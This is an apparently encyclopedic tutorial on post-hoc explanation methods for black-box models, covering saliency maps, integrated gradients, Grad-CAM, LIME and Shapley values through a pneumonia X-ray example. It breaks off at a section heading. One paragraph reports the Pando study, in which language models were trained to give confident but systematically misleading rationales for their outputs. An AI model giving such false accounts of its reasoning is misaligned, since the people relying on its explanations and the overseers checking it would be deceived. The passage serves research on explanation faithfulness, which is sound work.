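# Post-hoc explanations of black-box models: verbal explanations, saliency maps and similar cases

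## What does it mean to explain a black-box model after training?

A post-hoc explanation is information about a machine-learning model's prediction that people obtain after training, either from a separate procedure or from an additional output of the model. It may be a sentence that gives a reason, a picture that marks which parts of the input mattered, or a few similar past cases. Medicine, finance and criminal justice all use models that nobody can follow from input to output. People use post-hoc explanations to try to learn more from such a model than its prediction alone, though the model itself remains as opaque as before. Most of the dispute over these explanations is about whether they accurately describe the model and whether they help the people who read them.

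### Models, predictions and black boxes

A model here is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. In supervised learning, the most common kind, a training algorithm takes many inputs paired with the right outputs, such as chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and adjusts the numbers step by step to bring the function's outputs closer to the labels. A prediction is the trained model's output for a given input. Developers keep some labelled cases out of training and use them as test data to estimate how well the model will do on new cases.

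Many image classifiers are neural networks, which have adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the new list on. The list a layer computes for a given input is called its activation. The first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible label.

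Each step in a neural network's computation is school arithmetic. But a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and no human can follow them. The networks that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays used a design with 6,963,081 parameters, according to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the journal version of *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*.

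A black-box model is a model that a person cannot follow from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner does not disclose how it works. A ten-line scoring formula is a black box to a loan applicant if the bank keeps it secret. A network with seven million weights is too complex for even its engineers to follow, although they can inspect every weight.

In a hypothetical case, two hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train a pneumonia classifier. The scanner at hospital A prints a small marker in the upper corner of every image. Hospital A also treats most of the pneumonia patients, so the marker and the diagnosis tend to occur together in the training data, and the network learns to respond to both the lungs and the marker. For a new patient at hospital A, the network outputs 0.83 for pneumonia. This score comes partly from a cloudy patch in the lower right lung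 and partly from the marker. If someone painted over the marker, the same X-ray would get a lower score.

The marker is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Test data from the same two hospitals will not reveal the problem, because the marker predicts the label there as well as it did in training. Real classifiers use shortcuts too. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapping the side markers between X-rays shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19.

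### Two questions to ask of a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term. He separated two meanings of it, transparency, which concerns the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns the question "what else can the model tell me?"

A model can be transparent as a whole, in its parts or in its training algorithm. It is transparent as a whole if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each has an intuitive reading, such as a branch in a decision tree for patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. The training algorithm is transparent if one can prove, for instance, that it will converge to a single solution, which is possible for linear models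 but not for modern deep networks. The pneumonia classifier is not transparent as a whole, and there is no such proof for its training algorithm.

Post-hoc interpretability is a less demanding standard, because an explanation can be useful without describing how the model reached its output. Lipton compares such an explanation to an adviser's remarks when a doctoral student asks where to send a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can hardly combine that answer with what she already knows. Further remarks would help her, even if they don't describe the adviser's actual reasoning.

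People, too, are interpretable only through post-hoc explanations. Nobody can trace a doctor's diagnosis through her neurons, and Lipton points out that, for all anyone knows, people decide by one process and explain by another. Patients accept this kind of explanation from doctors every day, so it would be odd to dismiss it out of hand. It is also practical, because a hospital can keep an accurate opaque model and interpret it afterwards.

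People's explanations of themselves are often false, and Lipton warns that post-hoc explanations of models can mislead in the same way. Someone who tunes explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but wrong. Lipton compares this to admissions and hiring, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, adds that research on verbal and visual explanations had focused on their form and appeal and still lacked a rigorous standard of correctness.

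### Three explanations of the same 0.83

Lipton lists four common approaches: text, visualization, local explanations and explanation by example. He uses "visualization" mostly for pictures of what a model has learned overall, such as a two-dimensional chart in which cases with similar activations lie close together. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2018) likewise separates methods that show what a model has learned from those that show why it produced a particular output. Visualizations of the whole model are not covered below because they do not explain single predictions. The other three approaches do, and each would give the doctor at hospital A a different kind of explanation.

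Lipton's main example of a local explanation is the saliency map, also called feature attribution, which gives each part of one input (here, each pixel) a score estimating how much it mattered to the prediction. A common method uses the gradient of the output, which measures how much the output would change if a given pixel changed very slightly. Laid over the X-ray as colour, the scores might form a warm area over the lower right lung and a small warm spot in the corner. The doctor learns where to look, but not what about the lower right lung mattered. The map also applies only to this image, and changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

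A natural-language explanation is a justification in ordinary sentences, produced by the model that made the prediction or by another model. Here it might read, "Pneumonia is likely because the lower right lung shows consolidation, meaning that fluid has filled the air spaces." This gives the doctor a stated reason for the high number, which may not be the reason the model produced it. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to put the first model's strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. Training rewarded the second model for matching the players' explanations, whether or not its words fitted what the first model was doing.

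A case-based explanation shows, alongside the prediction, one or more labelled past cases that the model treats as similar to the new one. Cases count as similar when they are close in representation space, the space of the model's activations. A search procedure compares the new X-ray's activation with those of the training X-rays and returns the nearest. The doctor might see three earlier patients, two with confirmed pneumonia who recovered on antibiotics and one whose cloudy patch turned out to be heart failure. She learns which earlier patients this one is like, but she has to work out for herself how they are alike. The shared feature may be that the X-rays all came from hospital A.

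The procedures also differ in how much of the model they can use. A gradient is computed from the network's weights, and the search for neighbours uses its activations, but a separate model that writes sentences may have access only to the X-ray and the number. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) applies the term "post-hoc rationalisation" to explanations that come from another module, or from a system that has no more information than an outside observer. According to the paper, such explanations may account for the observed behaviour and still have little to do with the underlying decision or fault. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) extends this criticism to post-hoc methods in general, on the ground that they approximate outputs through a separate mechanism with no formal connection to the original model. That seems too sweeping for gradients and activations,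 which are quantities of the model itself, although an explanation based on them can still be wrong.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for strictly separating the two because many researchers conflated them or did not say which they were measuring.

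The X-ray example shows that an explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. The sentence about consolidation is plausible, since a radiologist could have written it, but it is unfaithful to the model's output of 0.83 because it leaves out the marker. A saliency map with a bright spot on the marker would be faithful on that point, but a busy doctor might well dismiss the spot as a glitch. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes is the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

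A post-hoc explanation need not be faithful to the model it explains. *GFGE* (2026) defines post-hoc interpretability as the ability to derive information about a trained model with an additional method, and notes that this guarantees neither fidelity nor any benefit to the user. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the problem to training, which optimizes prediction without tying the output to variables that a person could read. On this view, a post-hoc method can succeed, but the model is not built to ensure that it does.

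In *Pando* (2026), researchers planted a known decision rule in language models, then trained some of the models to add a short rationale that matched the rule and others to add one that did not. When questioned, the models trained on mismatched rationales gave confident and systematically misleading explanations. This shows that models can produce fluent false rationales, but because the researchers created the mismatch deliberately, it does not show how often such rationales arise in ordinary training.

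Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts can't establish whether an explanation is true to the model by judging whether it looks right. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so their verdicts measure plausibility. Improved user performance is not sufficient evidence either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that scores the words of a text and highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is designed to be false as an account of the model.

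Tests of faithfulness therefore have to be indirect, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions beneath the ones in use:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model reasons alike about similar inputs that get similar outputs. The explanation should then survive a trivial change to the input.
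- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Erasing the parts with the highest scores should then change the prediction.

All of these assumptions can fail. Two networks may agree on nearly every X-ray in a test set although only one of them responds to the marker. Jacovi and Goldberg explicitly do not endorse the assumption of independent contributions. They advise against asking simply whether a method is faithful or not. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it goes wrong. It is more useful to establish how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or on a given region of inputs. A saliency method might do well on X-rays without a marker and badly on those with one.

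### What someone wants the explanation for

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) includes the audience in its definition of explainability, because what counts as clear varies with the reader. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) distinguishes three audiences, who want different things: developers, professionals who work alongside a system, and people affected by its outputs.

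The doctor at hospital A wants to know whether to follow the advice. Molnar gives a similar example in *Goals of Interpretability*, in which officials who receive a forecast of unusually low water supply can check the explanation against what they know before they issue drought plans, and investigate if the two conflict. For this purpose, an explanation has to look different when the model is wrong than when it is right. The punctuation-mark system would meet this requirement even though its explanations are not faithful at all. An explanation that looks equally good in both cases encourages over-reliance, which means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong.

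A person harmed by a decision, such as a refused loan applicant, wants grounds to contest it. Lipton thinks an explanation can provide them only if it presents clear reasoning from falsifiable claims, and if the decision can be changed once those claims prove false. The explanation must also be faithful to the model, because an applicant who disproves the stated reason gains nothing if the model's output was based on something else.

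Developers want to find faults. The later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it may learn to label everything orange a basketball and still score well on held-out images. The developer of the pneumonia classifier likewise needs an explanation that highlights the marker, however implausible it looks. She also needs to check the right X-rays. As Mittelstadt and colleagues stress, an explanation of one decision covers only the part of the model relevant to that decision, and is not evidence that the model as a whole deserves trust. If she checks ten images from hospital B, where the scanner prints no marker, even perfectly faithful saliency maps won't show her that the classifier relies on it.

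## How is a saliency map computed?

A developer who suspects that the pneumonia classifier responds to hospital A's marker can compute a saliency map in several ways. She can measure how the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, measure how far it falls when she covers a patch of the image, or divide the whole output among the pixels. These methods compute different quantities, so one map may highlight the marker while another does not, even if both calculations are correct.

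*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many such disagreements to choices built into the methods, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and argues that no method is free of them. The formulas below show these choices. In them, $x$ is the input, a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ such as the brightness of each pixel, $f(x)$ is the model's output for the class in question, and $\phi_i$ is the score of part $i$.

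### The gradient of the score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image it behaves almost as if it were, and the gradient supplies the weights:

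$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The fraction is the gradient for pixel $i$ with all other pixels held fixed. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a bright spot on the map shows that the output is sensitive to that pixel, but not whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output. A colour pixel has three brightness values and therefore three gradients, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. They also used the network's raw score for the class instead of its probability, which can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

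A saliency map takes little computation because backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, calculates the gradients for all pixels at once by working backwards from the output through the layers. Each map takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the image's size, but computing it requires the network's weights.

The weakness of the gradient shows in a one-variable example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

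$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Suppose a function has one input, $x$, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the map would mark $x$ as unimportant, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Something similar can happen on an X-ray. Once a cloudy patch is dense enough for the network to be nearly certain of pneumonia, making it slightly denser barely changes the output, so the strongest evidence in the image may get some of the lowest scores.

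Two common variants do not fix this problem. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives 2 × 0 = 0. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. This removes much of the speckle from image maps, but a little noise around $x = 2$ does not move the input to where the function slopes, so the average is still 0.

### Covering part of the image

A larger change does reach the slope. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the output at each position. The resulting score, for a region $R$, is the drop in output:

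$$\phi_R = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } R \text{ in grey})$$

In one photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of the right breed fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's most probable label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still in view. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. The strength of an activation alone therefore doesn't show how important a feature is to the output.

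This method, called occlusion, requires no access to the network's internal workings. The developer only needs to run the model once for each position of the square and once on the uncovered image, so a grid of 20 by 20 positions takes 401 runs. She also has to choose the size of the square. If it is much larger than hospital A's marker, it will also hide some of the chest, and if it is much smaller than the cloudy patch, most of the patch will stay visible and the output may hardly change at any position.

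### Adding up gradients from a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient but collected it over a whole range of inputs, from a baseline up to the actual input. A baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of any feature, such as a black image. Their method, integrated gradients, gives each part the score

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

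where $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The expression in the brackets after $f$ is a blend of the two images. With a black baseline, the blends are copies of the X-ray that brighten from black to normal. The integral is the average gradient of pixel $i$ over all these copies, and the factor in front is the distance that the pixel's brightness has covered on the way.

For the one-variable example with baseline 0 and input 2, the blend is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 during the first half of the path, while $2\alpha$ is below 1, and 0 during the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, even though the gradient at the input itself is 0.

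A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, computing one gradient at each. With five points, this example uses 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the result is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 percent of the exact value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

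It is possible to notice that 0.8 is wrong without knowing the exact integral, thanks to a property called completeness. The scores must add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's rates of change along a path gives its total change. If the classifier outputs 0.83 for the X-ray and 0.03 for a black image, the attributions add up to 0.80. The lower right lung might get 0.45, the marker 0.25 and everything else 0.10. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". The values in a plain gradient map don't generally add up to the change in output, so they can only rank pixels.

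Sundararajan and colleagues used the property on a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46 percent of the prediction score and unbonded pairs for −3 percent. In a related network, several atoms got identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

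Completeness constrains only the total of the scores, not how it is split among the input features. Any smooth path from baseline to input satisfies it, including one that brightens the left half of the X-ray before the right, and different paths generally give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by also requiring that two features get equal scores if they play interchangeable roles in the function and have the same value as each other in both the input and the baseline. Among single paths, only the straight line always meets this requirement.

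They also require that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, even if the networks are built differently. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because the gradients depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions backwards through the network layer by layer, can violate it. Integrated gradients shows a developer how the output depends on the pixels, but by design it cannot distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Whether that is an advantage depends on what she wants to know.

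### Grad-CAM and the last convolutional layer

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes scores for regions of a layer inside the network rather than for single pixels. The method is for convolutional networks, in which a layer slides many small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Late layers respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and still preserve roughly where each pattern was in the image.

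The first step is to find out how much each feature map in the last convolutional layer matters to the class:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight $w_k$ is thus the average gradient of the class score over the whole feature map. The second step adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero:

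$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose one filter responds to cloudy tissue and has weight 0.5, and another responds to clear lung and has weight −0.3. A cell over the lower right lung, with activations 4 and 1, gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. A cell over healthy lung, with activations 0 and 5, gets −1.5, which is then set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and found that maps without this step located objects less well. However, dropping them also hides any evidence against pneumonia from the doctor.

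Computing the map takes only one forward pass and one partial backward pass. In the examples that Selvaraju and colleagues show, it closely resembles an occlusion map but requires a small fraction of the computation. However, the map is coarse. In the networks they mainly used, the last convolutional grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide. Enlarging the grid to the size of the X-ray produces soft patches of colour, and a warm patch in the upper corner could come from the marker or from the shoulder next to it. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by a fine-grained gradient map, a combination they call Guided Grad-CAM.

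### LIME's linear stand-in

The next two methods query the model without looking inside it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single input. LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, and for an image they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.

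It then creates thousands of altered copies, in each of which a random selection of the parts is missing. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which parts are present, and $x_z$ is the altered copy, with the missing superpixels in grey or the missing words deleted. The black-box model produces an output for every copy. Finally LIME looks for the linear model

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

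that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

The squared term is the error of the imitation on one copy. The weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ makes errors count more on copies close to the original, where $D$ is the distance between copy and original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight fades. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the explanation, and the method limits how many parts can have a non-zero coefficient, to ten in one of the image examples, so that a person can take in the result.

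Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, LIME gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Like the hospital marker, the word was a shortcut that could not be detected from the classifier's accuracy.

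LIME needs only the model's outputs, but it needs many. With 5,000 altered copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop. A prediction of the image network Inception took about ten minutes. LIME is also limited to explaining predictions in terms of the recognisable parts. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no selection of superpixels will show this, because they are all sepia. The straight-line imitation may also fit the model badly, even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

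### Shapley values

Occlusion removes one part from the complete input. Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff among players, and they take into account what a part contributes in every possible company. Imagine that the features arrive one at a time, in random order. Each gets credit for the change in output at its arrival, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all orders:

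$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of features that does not contain $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The difference in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features.

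Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and several earlier methods all produce explanations of the form $g(z)$ above. They proved that, within this class, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination of the other features. LIME's weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues chose by judgement, can violate the first or third condition.

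The theorem holds once someone has defined $v(S)$, which is difficult because a network can't run on half an X-ray. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output over cases that share the known features, and call the resulting scores SHAP values. Because this average is hard to estimate, they approximate it by filling in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones.

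A small example shows how much depends on that step. A model receives two yes-or-no features, whether the X-ray shows the marker and whether the patient was at hospital A. Half the patients come from hospital A, and the marker appears on all of their X-rays and no others. The model outputs 1 if the marker is present and 0 if not, ignoring the hospital. For a patient from hospital A, the output is 1 and the overall average is 0.5, so the difference of 0.5 has to be divided between the two features. Under the exact definition, either feature is enough to determine the output, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses the hospital. The approximation treats the features as independent, so the marker gets the whole 0.5.

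The approximation is therefore better for a developer who wants to know what the model uses. However, it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a marked X-ray from hospital B, and the model's training gives us no reason to expect sensible outputs for them. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers disagree about which version to prefer. They recommend that anyone who reports Shapley values at least name the version used.

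Exact values require every combination of features. Twenty features have 1,048,576 combinations, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond that number. Kernel SHAP, the approximation by Lundberg and Lee, samples some of the combinations and fits a linear model as LIME does, with different weights:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

Here $s$ is the number of features present, and $\binom{n}{s}$ is the number of ways to choose $s$ features out of $n$. With four features, each combination of one or three features gets a weight of 0.25, and each combination of two gets 0.125. The weight for none or all four is infinite, which forces the linear model to match the original model exactly in those two cases. If the fit uses these weights and includes all combinations, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values.

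### Access and cost

| Method | What it needs from the model | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | Outputs | One run per position of the square, plus one |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 gradient computations, sometimes 1,000 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and one layer's activations | One forward and one partial backward pass |
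| LIME | Outputs | One run per altered copy, for instance 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | At least one run for each of $2^n$ combinations |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | At least one run per sampled combination |

Access to the model matters most to outsiders. An auditor of a bank's secret scoring formula could use any method that needs only outputs, provided that the bank let her submit thousands of invented applicants. A refused applicant without that access could not use these methods.

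### One model that needs both features and one that needs either

An example with two features shows how much the choice of method matters. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a patient has a fever and 0 if not, and let $x_2$ be the same for a cough. An AND model, $f = x_1 x_2$, outputs 1 only if she has both. An OR model, $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, outputs 1 if she has at least one. The patient in this example has both symptoms, so both models output 1 for her. The baseline is a patient with neither symptom.

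Occlusion removes one symptom at a time. Removing either symptom drops the AND model's output from 1 to 0, so each symptom scores 1. The OR model's output stays at 1 because the other symptom is still present, so each symptom scores 0.

Integrated gradients moves both features together from 0 to 1, so both have the same value $\alpha$ at each point on the path. The gradient for fever is $\alpha$ in the AND model and $1 - \alpha$ in the OR model, and both average ½ over the path. Shapley values average fever's contribution over both orders in which the features can be added. In the AND model, fever adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. These values are swapped in the OR model, so the average is ½ in both.

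| Method | AND: fever, cough | OR: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

A doctor who sees scores of ½ and ½ cannot tell whether the prediction would change if the cough had been recorded by mistake. It would change with the AND model but not with the OR model. Occlusion shows this correctly in both cases, but its scores of zero for the OR model suggest that neither symptom affected the output, and its scores for the AND model add up to twice the output. The OR pattern could occur on an X-ray with shadows in both lungs. If either shadow is enough for the network's prediction, covering one with the grey square doesn't change the output, so the map stays blank.

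LIME's scores depend on the width $\sigma$, a setting that controls how fast the weights fade and that most readers of the explanation will never see. If all four combinations of symptoms count equally, the best linear fit gives each symptom ½ in both models. If the weights fade so fast that the patient with neither symptom hardly counts, the fit approaches the occlusion scores.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the path, while Shapley values assign ½ to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective", and they admit that their method does not address how features interact. Sarpong and Commey describe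 extensions that also score pairs of features. These scores are based on $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$, which distinguishes the AND model (+1) from the OR model (−1), but an image with 50,000 pixels has more than a billion pairs to score.

### What the baseline changes

The choice of baseline can change the scores as much as the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey return to the AND model and change the baseline from a patient with neither symptom to one with a fever but no cough. Integrated gradients now gives the fever 0 and the cough 1, instead of ½ each. The model and the patient being explained are the same, but the baseline patient already has a fever, so only the cough can account for the difference in output.

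For images the baseline is usually a colour. Because the formula includes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel with the same brightness as the baseline scores exactly zero, whatever its gradient. On a chest X-ray, air looks dark and dense tissue looks white. When a lung collapses, air collects around it and shows up as a dark region without the fine markings of lung tissue. A classifier for collapsed lungs may depend on that darkness, but with a black baseline its map will show little or nothing there.

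A classifier whose input is a single pixel shows how the score depends on the baseline. Brightness $x$ runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the output is $f = 1 - x$, so a darker pixel is rated more suspicious. If the pixel is black, the output is 1. The score is then (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 with a black baseline, (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 with a mid-grey baseline, and (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 with a white baseline. All three scores satisfy completeness, because the output for the baseline changes too.

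A white baseline does not always work. If hospital A's marker is printed in white, a white baseline gives the marker's pixels a score of zero, and the developer misses the marker she was looking for.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal of its own and gives an output close to zero. A near-zero output is not enough, because someone can alter a photograph imperceptibly so that the network gives it a near-zero score for "elephant", and traces of that alteration would then show up in the map. They considered a black image suitable for object recognition and also used one for retinal scans. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares several ways of choosing a baseline and the assumptions implicit in each. One option is a blurred copy of the image, which keeps the overall brightness and removes only detail. Another is to average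 the scores over many baselines drawn from the training images. This avoids favouring one colour, but in the pneumonia case it can understate the marker's importance. If nine in ten training images come from hospital A, nine in ten baselines already contain the marker, and comparisons with those baselines give its pixels a score of zero.

Most methods without an explicit $x'$ also have a baseline. In occlusion it is the grey of the square, in LIME the grey of the missing superpixels, and in SHAP the cases used to fill in the unknown features. A developer can pick the baseline that fits her question. If she wants to know why a patient got a higher score than a healthy one, a healthy patient's X-ray is a more sensible baseline than a black image.

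### Text and language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. It uses these embeddings to compute a probability for every possible next token. To apply the formulas, we first choose an output to explain, such as the probability that the next token is "pneumonia". That probability, or the raw score it is computed from, is $f$, and the tokens of the prompt are the features.

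Integrated gradients changes an input gradually, which is possible with a pixel's brightness but not with a word. For text, the method therefore works on the embeddings, whose numbers can shrink smoothly to zero. Each number gets a score, and a token's score is the sum over its embedding, so completeness still holds. Sundararajan and colleagues used embeddings of all zeros as the baseline. No real text corresponds to this input, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In their English-to-German translation model, most of the credit for "und" went to "and" and most of the credit for "morgen" to "morning". In a model that sorted questions by the type of answer, the scores revealed that the name "Charles" counted towards a yes-or-no question, which was an accident of the data.

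Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, list three alternatives to such attribution methods. One is to alter or delete words and run the model again, as LIME does. Another is to train a model that first selects a short passage and then predicts from that passage alone. The third is to use the attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the model draws on each token when it processes another. The model already computes these weights, so using them takes no extra computation. But Sundararajan and colleagues objected that information also reached the output by other routes in the networks of the time. The objection still applies to current language models, where attention is only one of the operations in each layer. Attention also limits DeepLIFT, a substitute for integrated gradients that takes less computation.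 Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT comes close to integrated gradients only in simple kinds of network, which exclude those with attention layers.

Chat models are harder to explain than classifiers because each answer consists of many predictions. Explaining each token of a 300-token answer with 100 points per token takes 30,000 gradient computations. Each token the model writes also becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model is given a patient's record, writes "The oxygen level is low and the X-ray is cloudy, which suggests", and continues with "pneumonia". Much of the credit for "pneumonia" may go to the words just before it, which the model wrote itself, and little to the record. A developer can avoid this by taking the probability of the whole answer as $f$ and scoring only the tokens of the record. Once the answer exists, the model can compute that probability in a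 single pass, so this takes no more gradient computations than explaining one token. However, the resulting map doesn't separate the reasons for the diagnosis from the reasons for the wording.

Users who can access a model only through a company's website or API cannot compute gradients, but they can delete a sentence from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. If the service does not report probabilities and the model picks its words partly at random, they have to run each version of the prompt many times to distinguish the effect of the deletion from random variation.

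## Does a saliency map show what the model relied on?

Nobody can check a saliency map for the pneumonia classifier directly, because there is no list of the pixels the classifier relied on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues noted in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a developer who had such a list would not need the map. Researchers therefore test the maps indirectly. They scramble the network and see whether the map changes, delete the highlighted pixels and see whether accuracy falls, or compare the map with an expert's outline of the disease. The tests often give conflicting results about which methods are good, and critics have found that each test also measures something other than faithfulness.

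### Randomizing the network

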